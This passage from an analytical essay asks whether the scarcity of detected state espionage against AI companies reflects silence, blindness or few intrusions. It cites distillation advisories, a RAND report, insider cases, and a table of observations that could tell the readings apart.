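A record with no detected intrusions looks the same whether spies evaded detection or never came. Anyone who cites the lack of evidence as a sign of undetected theft therefore needs some other reason to think that spies got in, such as a rival suddenly using an unpublished method. Even then, the rival could have learned the method from a former employee or developed it independently.

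### The case for few intrusions

States may have easier ways to get what they want. In their joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI name six Chinese companies that collected billions of tokens (fragments of text) from US models through distillation, which the agencies describe as the core of the companies' development strategy. The companies reached the models through ordinary subscriptions, cloud providers and networks of proxies. The agencies say distillation greatly shortened the companies' development times and lowered their costs. A developer that already had a stolen copy of Claude or GPT would have less need to send millions of disguised requests to Anthropic or OpenAI, although an intelligence agency might hold a copy without sharing it with developers.

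Spies can also get training methods from people. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the techniques behind AI progress. The experts consulted for the report thought human intelligence and weaknesses in personnel and procedures were highly feasible routes for attackers at all five levels of capability in the study. For example, a researcher might reveal a valuable technique in a casual conversation, and no security tool would record an intrusion.

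Recent cases fit this account. The Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that in October 2026, authorities charged an OpenAI engineer with installing a recording device in a conference room to capture conversations about the company's technology. Bhutia's *Espionage Comes For AI* suggests that this may be the first confirmed case of spying inside an AI company. Even if the court convicts the engineer, the case wouldn't count toward K, because a microphone in a meeting room isn't an intrusion into computer systems. Constantin reports that Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there. A spy who gets hired may have permission to read everything they steal.

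But a state can use more than one method. Distillation copies what a model can do, but it doesn't give the thief the model's weights or a full account of how its developer trained it. Training methods are valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. An agency that can learn some of these methods in conversation may still want the files. At least one suspected state group, SweetSpecter, has tried to break into OpenAI by emailing its staff.

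### Observations that would separate the readings

The next table sets out what each reading predicts.

| Observation | Mostly silence | Mostly blindness | Few intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator asks AI companies in confidence for every intrusion they know of | Many undisclosed cases | Few cases | Few cases |
| Outside investigators search the companies' networks | Mostly cases the companies already knew about | Many new cases | Few cases of any kind |
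| A government obtains spying groups' lists of victims | AI companies that already knew | AI companies that didn't know | Few or no AI companies |
| A new law requires companies to disclose theft of research | A rise in public cases | Little change | Little change |
| Companies improve their monitoring and keep logs for longer | Little change in what they detect | More detected cases, including old ones | Little change |

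A confidential survey would be the easiest test, and the SEC's letters after SolarWinds show that a regulator can ask companies about undisclosed intrusions. The survey would reveal whether companies are hiding many intrusions, but a low count could mean either that few occurred or that companies failed to detect them. Telling these apart would require a search for intrusions or a list of them from the spies themselves. Even a search that found nothing would not prove there had been no intrusion, because there may be no traces of a spy who left a year ago and the logs may be gone.

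Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 provides a small test of the silence reading, because the company now has to disclose material incidents under Item 1.05. A filing about stolen research would show that at least one leading developer had detected such a theft. A first year without a filing would show very little, because even if Anthropic detected two espionage intrusions a year and each had a one-in-ten chance of being material, the chance of no filing that year would be 81%.
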